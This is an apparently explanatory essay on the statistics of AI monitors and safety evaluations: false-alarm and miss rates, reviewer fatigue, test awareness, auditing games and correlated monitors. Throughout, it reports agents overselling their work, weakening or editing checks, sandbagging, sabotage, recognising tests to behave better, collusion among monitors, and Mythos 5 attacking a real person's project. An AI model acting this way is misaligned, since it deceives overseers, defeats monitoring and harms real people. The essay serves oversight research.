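The number of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of model. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf language models on transcripts from six public datasets, using the same instructions and the same threshold for flagging reward hacking. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless transcripts, and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. In the 100,000-session example, those rates would produce about 2,200 and 35,300 false alarms. GPT-5 Nano tended to give everything a high suspicion score, so a higher threshold would remove many of its false alarms. But it was also the worst of the six at scoring reward hacking above harmless work, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

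Four of the models caught 25 to 28 percentage points less of the reward hacking on the two datasets where agents used tools over many turns, which is the kind of session a monitor of coding agents has to read. The other measures suggest that their false-alarm rates changed by less than eight points, so a developer who tracked only false alarms could easily have missed the decline. Quan and colleagues can't say what caused it, because the tasks, the transcript lengths and the original researchers' labelling methods all changed at once.

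### Error rates on real work

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the work of its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning. Over tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Even if all 1,000 were false, they would amount to only 0.01% of ten million sessions, 1/500 of the false-alarm rate METR was prepared to accept.

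These figures are consistent with any miss rate. If one session in 1,000 had a moderate problem, ten million sessions would contain 10,000 problems, and 1,000 alerts could have caught at most a tenth of them. Either such problems were rarer than that or the monitor missed most of them. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, as well as problems they hadn't reported. This is good evidence about conspicuous failures but weak evidence about well-hidden ones, which employees would be unlikely to report.

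Transluce, a research organisation, studied coding agents outside the big developers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) describes using a language-model judge to check 8,600 real sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour: overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work without permission. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert.

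| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe monitor evasion** | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| **Severe overselling** | 1.8% | 0.1% |

These misbehaviour rates are based on the judge's flags, some of which could be false. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate could produce higher rates from harmless sessions alone. Transluce's own sessions suggest that this judge's false-alarm rate was much lower. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions for severe evasion, it would have raised about 37 such flags in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, but it raised at most one. Its false-alarm rate may have been higher in the public sessions, which came from other users and projects.

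Zhang and colleagues mostly checked for false alarms. They read severe flags by hand and rewrote the judge's instructions, then had a second model argue against each severe flag. They also compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand, and only this comparison could reveal cases the judge had wrongly cleared. The figures for severe misbehaviour are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

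### Why misses are harder to count

A company can estimate how many of its alarms are false by reading a sample of them. If it read 200 of the 5,085 alarms in the example, it would expect to find three or four true ones, and would know that nearly all the unread alarms were false too.

To find misses, the company has to search the clearances. There are 10 misses among 94,915 clearances, so a reviewer who picked clearances at random would read about 9,500 for each miss found. If they read 1,000, they would have a 90% chance of finding no misses. Even if there were 285 misses, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none, so a company that found none couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that its monitor was missing three-quarters of all harmful sessions.

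Developers can avoid this problem by testing a monitor on cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. The new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. But a replay can include only incidents that someone noticed the first time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Simulated attacks can cover failures that haven't happened yet, if the testers think of them. Random audits can also find failures that nobody thought of, but they are limited by the arithmetic above.

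A company can also estimate how many sessions are harmful without finding each one. Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors they tested aren't suitable where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common a behaviour is. If the company knows its monitor's error rates, it can work out the number of harmful sessions from the number of alarms. If all 100,000 sessions were harmless, the monitor would raise 5,000 alarms. It raised 5,085, and each harmful session adds an average of 0.85 alarms (the 90% detection rate minus the 5% false alarm rate), so there must be about 100 harmful sessions.

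This method works much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. If the company thought its monitor's false-alarm rate was 4.9% when it was really 5%, it would estimate 217 harmful sessions. If it thought the rate was 5.1%, its estimate would be negative. With 10,000 harmful sessions, assuming 4.9% would raise the estimate only to about 10,100. Reward hacking in a difficult set of tests may be common enough for the method to work, but a serious breach that happens once in 1,000 sessions probably isn't.

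### How people respond to a monitor's mistakes

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system: compliance, which means acting on an alarm, and reliance, which means relaxing when there is no alarm. A reviewer who opens every flagged session and never opens a cleared one shows a lot of both.

One would expect false alarms to make reviewers less likely to act on alarms (compliance) and misses to make them less likely to trust clearances (reliance). If those were the only effects, a company could manage the two kinds of error separately, because even many false alarms would not change how reviewers treated clearances.

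In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task on a screen while watching for system failures with help from an automated aid. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more.

A likely reason is that people notice false alarms more than misses. Each false alarm interrupts them and then turns out to be wrong, which makes the whole system look unreliable, whereas they may never learn about a miss. This was a small laboratory study in which failures were far more common than harmful sessions are in the example. It also can't show that false alarms are worse when a single miss could be a disaster, because the students faced no such risk.

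Lower reliance can be useful if people check for themselves instead. That is realistic when they can glance at a gauge. It is less realistic for a reviewer of coding agents, who would have to read a session that might have run for hours and would already have thousands of alarms to get through.

Hospitals provide better evidence about people at work. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work for 210 hours for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when there had been more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, a pattern usually called alarm fatigue.

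The study was observational, so something else may have slowed the nurses down. They may also have had good reasons not to hurry, such as having just seen that the patient was fine. And an alarm that requires no action isn't always false, since a patient's oxygen level can really drop and then recover on its own. Still, the ward resembles the 100,000-session example, where 98% of alarms are false. The main difference is that a hospital alarm interrupts whatever a nurse is doing, while a company can put an AI monitor's alarms in a queue. I expect a queue to tire reviewers less, though a reviewer who has closed 200 false alarms in a day may well read the next alarm less carefully.

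OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The user knows the task and can often recognise a false alarm quickly. But they want the work finished, and after a dozen mistaken pauses they may resume the session without checking. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions.

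A clearance can also make people less careful. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade article about AI in security monitoring, reports that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its advice. The claim is secondhand, so the figure deserves little weight, but Meyer's idea of reliance would predict an effect in that direction. If the effect is real, a mistaken clearance is worse than no report, at least when someone would otherwise have looked at the session.

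### A thousand checks for five thousand alarms

Even reviewers who never tire can check only a limited number of alarms. Suppose the company in the example has enough staff to check 1,000 of its 5,085 alarms. If the reviewers choose at random, they will find about 18 of the 100 harmful sessions. The monitor flagged 90 of the 100, but about 72 of those will be among the unchecked alarms.

Suppose the company switches to a stricter monitor, which flags only 70% of harmful sessions but just 0.5% of harmless ones. It raises about 570 alarms. The reviewers can check them all, and they find 70 harmful sessions. That is almost four times as many as they found with the lenient monitor, even though the strict one misses three times as many harmful sessions. Reviewers would find more with the lenient monitor only if they could check more than about 3,950 of its alarms.

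These numbers are for reviewers who recognise every harmful session they open, but people can be much less reliable. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors at one threshold caught 51% of the sabotaged research and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest research. With those error rates, reviewers of the lenient monitor's alarms would recognise 9 harmful sessions and wrongly flag about 300 harmless ones, while reviewers of the strict monitor's alarms would recognise 36 and wrongly flag about 155.

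Random checking is wasteful if the monitor provides a score, and in this example the order in which reviewers read the alarms matters far more than the threshold. Suppose the lenient and strict monitors are the same monitor with two different thresholds. The strict monitor's 570 alarms are then the 570 highest-scoring alarms in the lenient monitor's pile, so reviewers who start at the top will find the same 70 harmful sessions. Their other 430 checks can go to the next alarms, where they will find about two more, for a total of about 72, slightly more than with the strict monitor.

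Ranking alarms by score helps only if the scores differ, and METR found that its monitors rarely used the numbers between 0 and 10. If all 5,085 alarms have a score of 10, ranking them is no better than choosing at random, and reviewers would again find 18.

Reviewers should also consider how bad the harm would be. An alarm with a 12% chance of revealing a harm of 20 has an expected harm of 2.4. An alarm with a 1% chance of revealing a harm of 5,000 has an expected harm of 50, so reviewers should open it first even though it is probably false. Suppose that 10 of the lenient monitor's 90 true alarms concern severe harm. Reviewers who check 1,000 alarms at random would find about 18 harmful sessions, about two of them severe. Now suppose that the monitor labels 500 alarms as potentially severe, and that these include eight of the 10 severe cases but none of the milder ones. Reviewers who check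 those 500 first, and then 500 of the others at random, would find about 17 harmful sessions, about eight of them severe.

This depends on who assigns the labels, since the models in Golchin and Wetter's experiment labelled even their more serious misbehaviour as low severity. A company would do better to rank alarms by facts it can check in its own logs, such as whether the agent could delete customer data.

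### Should a monitor always err towards alarm?

People who think a miss is much worse than a false alarm often conclude that a monitor should raise an alarm in every doubtful case. We can test this advice on the two monitors. The table assumes that a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, that reviewers make no mistakes, and that sessions continue unless stopped. It doesn't count the reviewers' time.

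| What the company does with alarms | Total cost with the lenient monitor | Total cost with the strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every flagged session automatically | 9,995 | 15,500 |
| Checks up to 1,000 at random and stops the harmful ones | 41,150 | 15,000 |
| Checks up to 1,000, highest scores first, and stops the harmful ones | 14,050 | 15,000 |

The advice is right if software acts on the alarms, because each extra alarm then causes at most one needless stop, which does little harm compared with a miss. It is badly wrong if people have to act on the alarms and pick which ones to check at random, because each extra false alarm makes them less likely to reach a true one. Ranking the alarms makes the advice right again, but by a small margin that could disappear if the longer list made reviewers less careful.

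So even if misses are very harmful, that alone doesn't justify a low threshold. The company also has to know what will happen to the additional alarms. A threshold that suits an automatic pause may be much too low for sending cases to people, even when the same monitor does both. Each false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes, but if the reviewer would have spent those minutes on a true alarm, the false alarm also makes a miss more likely.

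A developer who trains a monitor to favour alarms can also give it a stronger preference for them than intended. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its results were, and then for its results on models in which they had planted a behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

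Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. To keep false alarms from rising, they also had to train the auditor on models with nothing planted in them. When these models made up half of the training cases, the auditor stayed above 99% on their measure of avoiding false alarms, and its overall score matched that of Opus 4.6, a more capable model. This suggests that a developer doesn't always have to choose between few false alarms and good investigations.

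Companies can also place automated checks between the monitor and the reviewers. OpenAI lists four automated layers that come before a human response: probes, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates it and a further automated investigation. Suppose the company in the example adds just one check, which confirms 90% of the lenient monitor's true alarms and 1% of its false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 131 alarms, 81 of them true. They would find more harmful sessions than with either the strict monitor or the ranked list, and would read far fewer alarms. In practice, the added check may reject more than 10% of the true alarms.

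## Is a "safe" verdict from an evaluation weaker evidence than a "dangerous" one?

When an evaluator judges a whole model, one example can prove that the model is capable of harm. If a model breaks into a test network by its own skill, it can break into networks like that one, even if its other 999 attempts failed. If it fails all 1,000 attempts, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor tools, or it may have failed on purpose.

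Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent deletes databases. The evaluator may need only a few incidents and can check each one by hand, so most of the effort should go into not overlooking any.

A single example is much weaker evidence when the question is how often a model misbehaves. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. A model that leaks a password once in ten million sessions is a much smaller problem than one that does it every day, but one transcript of a leak could come from either.

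### How much do clean tests prove?

If a model misbehaves in a share p of tests, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. This is also the base rate in the 100,000-session example, so a model with a perfect record over 3,000 tests could still be responsible for all 100 harmful sessions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

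If the model fails one test in 3,000 instead of none, the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Someone who cares only about the rate should treat the two results as similar, even if one evaluator would call the first model "safe" and another would call the second "dangerous". But the failure also gives evaluators a transcript to read, and they may find a worse problem in it than they would expect from the count alone.

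The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and a model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is about 10%. UK AISI's sabotage tests had 297 scenarios and found no unprompted sabotage, so the bound is about 1% if each scenario counts once. UK AISI warned that this did not show that models would never undermine safety work. It had tested a limited number of scenarios, and it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

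### What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. A model that passes 3,000 ten-minute tests may still go wrong in the tenth hour of a job, and more ten-minute tests won't reveal that failure. The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, because the bound then applies only to its behaviour in tests.

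Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is a saboteur, which here means that it sabotages 1% of its tasks. A saboteur has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so 300 clean tests reduce the probability that the model is a saboteur from 10% to about 0.5%. Now suppose that one saboteur in five recognises every test and behaves well. The same 300 clean tests then reduce the probability only to 2.6%, and further tests can't reduce it below about 2.2%. The evaluators would learn more from making the tests harder to recognise than from running more of them.

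Models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

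Newer models not only recognise tests when asked but also think about whether they are being tested without being prompted. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

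The 96% of runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested still have some value as evidence. The model may not have believed it was in a test, and if it wonders about tests all the time, it may do so in real use as well. On the most pessimistic reading, only the other 4% of runs would count as evidence, so 3,000 clean tests would count as only 120, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even those runs might not be safe to count, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The same news report says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

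### Do models behave better when they suspect a test?

The best evidence would come from changing only what a model believes about the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did something close to this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* reports that removing the models' awareness of being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In the first case, the unedited tests therefore understated the rate by almost half.

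Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour much more in one version than in another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a developer can't assume the effect measured on one model applies to the next.

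*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites evidence from Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This may only be because obvious hazards make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In one episode, a model noticed that it was in a simulated evaluation, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

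An evaluator that can't estimate how much awareness of being tested affected a model's behaviour may have to withhold its verdict. Apollo tested two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the models mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think the results provided much evidence, according to a passage from Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the outcome as a refusal to issue an assessment.

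### Can auditors find models that are known to be bad?

Researchers can measure the reliability of both verdicts by planting a fault in some models and asking auditors to identify which ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this with two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, meaning to underperform on some tests unless they received a password. It could also add odd habits to any of the five, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models.

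The blue team did badly in both phases. In the first, it flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three harmless models. Taylor and Bloom write in an informal summary that it gave each harmless model a more than 90% chance of sandbagging. It gave the other sandbagger only 25% and called it "the only model that should be deployed". Once training was allowed, the blue team caught that sandbagger and cleared one of the harmless models, but it missed the sandbagger it had flagged in the first phase.

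Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had much better results with an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each audit, using the same settings as Anthropic's real audits. A human auditor then had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two harmless models, and got all five right.

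| | Sandbagging game, first phase | Sandbagging game, second phase | Open-saboteur audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad models flagged** | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| **Harmless models flagged** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The sandbagging game gives as much reason to doubt "dangerous" verdicts as "safe" ones. In both phases, the blue team flagged a larger share of the harmless models than of the sandbaggers, so a flag was no reason to suspect a model. The saboteur audit, by contrast, shows that a clean result can be informative, because an auditor who reliably catches open saboteurs can rule out open sabotage in the models that pass.

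Neither experiment is large enough to give error rates. By the same 95% standard as the rule of three, an auditor who catches three saboteurs out of three might catch as few as 37% in the long run, and one who flags neither of two harmless models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

The saboteur audit also left out the hardest cases. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the models to hide their intentions, to recognise audits, or to make their work slightly worse in ways that look like honest mistakes. The saboteurs misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to find. But the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the saboteurs stood out less.

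On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left the incriminating examples out of its overall reports on the other two models, and those two models' average scores looked no worse than the harmless models' scores. The human auditor identified those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. If one confirmed example is enough to prove that a model sabotages work, averaging scores over thousands of transcripts can easily hide that evidence.

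The sandbagging game suggests a way to measure a model's ability without deciding whether it is sandbagging. Training a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that kind of test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can write malicious code can train it, test it again and use the better score. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with password-triggered faults may be easier to restore than models that decide for themselves to underperform.

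### How can a "dangerous" verdict be wrong?

A long series of tests gives a faulty grader many chances to raise a false alarm. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, a harmless model has a 26% chance of at least one flag over 300 tests and a 95% chance over 3,000. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that the model sabotages 1% of its tasks, and that a sabotaging model can't tell when it is being tested. With this grader, getting at least one flag in 300 tests raises that 10% to only about 29%. Running more tests therefore makes a clean result stronger evidence of safety, but it makes a flag weaker evidence of danger until someone reads the flagged transcript.

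Reading the flagged transcript solves much of this problem, but people can also dismiss a true alarm too quickly. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice first assumed the graders had bugs. Closer inspection showed that the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code.

A high score on a test of dangerous skills can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and agents that changed the scoring code to report success. These scores reflect an ability to search or cheat, which may matter, but they overstate the ability to hack. Similar errors also make models look too safe. In one set of tasks, a scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability by 16%.

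Cheating can be alarming for a reason the test wasn't designed to measure. UK AISI accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The test couldn't measure the model's skill at the original task, but the attempt was good evidence that the model would go outside the test to get a result.

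The scenario can also push a model towards misbehaviour. The title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* gives one explanation, that models misbehave to give researchers what they seem to want. Li and colleagues mention another, that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Experts disagree about whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews.

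### Do more realistic tests give different answers?

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to reduce the problem by making coding audits more realistic. They showed a language-model judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript, so audits indistinguishable from real use would score 50%.

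In five scenarios that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on a coding task, the automated auditor normally invented the instructions, tools and code that the model saw, and its average win rate was 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code.

The added realism made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Cheating should have decreased if the artificial setting had been provoking it, and increased if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. The result is mild evidence against both effects in this model, although they could have cancelled out. The judge also still identified about two-thirds of the audits, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real.

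Realistic tests were harder to build when the stakes were higher. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real materials left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had also found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the task itself can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Evaluators' tests are therefore least realistic for the most harmful behaviour.

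But real dangerous situations can look like tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge real conversations containing harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might therefore also behave well in some of the real situations that matter most, while a model that thinks nothing counts in a test might behave badly in them.

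Mythos 5 did the opposite in July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking exercise with internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The model had wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

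Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model says that it is in a simulation. Yet they partly discount good behaviour on similar grounds, since they think the newer Opus 5.5 may have refrained from attacking partly because it suspected that its behaviour was being tested. The two cases differ because a dangerous model that suspects such a test has a motive to behave well, so good behaviour does little to distinguish it from a safe one. Believing that it was in a simulation is a weaker excuse for bad behaviour once a model has shown that it can mistake real people for simulated ones, though it would be a better excuse for a model that reliably told the two apart.

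The investigation also shows why evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's own answers. In simulated reruns, the researchers edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly said that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it still attacked every time the researchers let it continue the task with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

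### What should each verdict have to show?

Before a developer relies on a "dangerous" verdict, someone needs to read the transcript and check the grader's decision. If the verdict concerns a skill, the transcript should show the model using that skill rather than finding the answer online. If it concerns a tendency, the behaviour should reappear after the evaluator removes any hints that invite it. The verdict should also state the test conditions. The 9 bad runs out of 43 came from a model that had a hacking task, internet access and no cyber safeguards, so they don't imply that a fifth of ordinary coding sessions would also go badly.

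A "safe" verdict needs more support than a "dangerous" one because no single transcript can confirm it. The evaluator should report how many independent situations the tests covered and what failure rate they can rule out. They should also show that the same procedure catches models with a planted fault of the relevant kind. An audit that catches models that sabotage openly supports a verdict of "no open sabotage", but a verdict of "no hidden sabotage" would require testing the audit on models that hide their sabotage. For dangerous skills, the evaluator should use the model's score after a serious attempt to bring out its best performance.

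The evaluator should also measure how test awareness affects the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount the clean results.

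Even a well-supported "safe" verdict may need backing from other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the clean alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking it very unlikely that a model has severe hidden faults that affect its behaviour everywhere. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models. These three don't depend on a model failing to recognise a particular test, although experience with earlier models rests partly on older tests with the same weakness.

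## How should several monitors be combined, and how should clearances be checked?

A company that doubts its monitor can run a second one over the same sessions, but it then needs a rule for when the two disagree. Engineers have such rules for the sensors that trigger emergency shutdowns at chemical plants. Like an AI monitor, a sensor can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, which shuts the plant down unnecessarily.

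*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains the trade-off with two safety valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency goes uncontrolled only if both fail to close. But the pair causes more needless shutdowns than a single valve would, because either one can close by mistake.

In "one out of two" voting, as engineers call it, either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown on its own. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, gives example figures. Going from one sensor to one-out-of-two voting cuts the chance of failing to shut down in an emergency from 3.3% to 0.14%, but doubles the rate of needless shutdowns. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates needless shutdowns, but raises the chance of failure to 6.6%, twice that of a single sensor. Two-out-of-three voting has both a lower chance of failure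 and fewer needless shutdowns than a single sensor.

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are the international standards for these systems. Ye writes that IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of needless shutdowns, but that neither standard gives a formula for calculating that rate. Ye also writes that engineers often concentrate on missed dangers. Too many false alarms can themselves cause missed dangers, because operators who lose trust in a system that keeps shutting down may bypass it.

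The same rules work for AI monitors. Suppose that each monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones, as in the 100,000-session example, and that their errors are independent. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm, only 1% of harmful sessions get past both (10% × 10%). The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, because a harmless session now avoids an alarm only if both monitors clear it.

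| Rule for raising an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 5% | 9,995 |
| Either of two | 1% | 9.75% | 10,240 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.25% | 9,750 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2,120 |

The total cost assumes that the company stops every flagged session and that a miss is 500 times as bad as a needless stop. It leaves out the cost of running the monitors.

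At that ratio, a second monitor barely helps under either rule. If only one of the two monitors flags a session, the chance that the session is harmful is 0.19%. That is very close to the 0.2% at which stopping becomes worthwhile, so it makes little difference whether the rule stops the session. A third monitor breaks the tie and cuts the total by almost four-fifths.

### When monitors miss the same sessions

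Now suppose that the monitors all share half of their misses. Two monitors then miss the same 5% of harmful sessions, and their other misses occasionally coincide, so the either-of-two rule misses about 5.3% instead of 1%. Ten such monitors would still miss 5%. The next table assumes that the monitors also share half of their false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
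|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 5.3% | 7.4% | 10,060 |
| Both of two | 14.7% | 2.6% | 9,930 |
| Two of three | 5.8% | 2.7% | 5,570 |

Two-out-of-three voting is still the best of these rules, but it now saves about 4,400 compared with a single monitor, instead of 7,900.

Engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, report that a checklist in IEC 61508 gives beta factors between 1% and 10% for sensors. With a beta factor of 10%, the either-of-two rule would miss only 1.8% of harmful sessions.

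Components can fail together when they share a design, software or staff, and AI monitors can share all three. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, and different models trained on much the same text may have learned the same mistaken idea of what sabotage looks like.

Collusion would also cause shared misses, since copies of one monitor could all ignore the same sessions. If a company measured the overlap in misses using ordinary mistakes, its estimate would be far too low, because the copies would fail together mainly on deliberate harm.

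### How much do different models' mistakes overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

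A monitor that answers only yes or no can be wrong about a harmful session in only one way, so how often two models fail on the same case matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n judges with an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. The nine judges were therefore worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

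When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, so a unanimous clearance can be much weaker evidence than it looks. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

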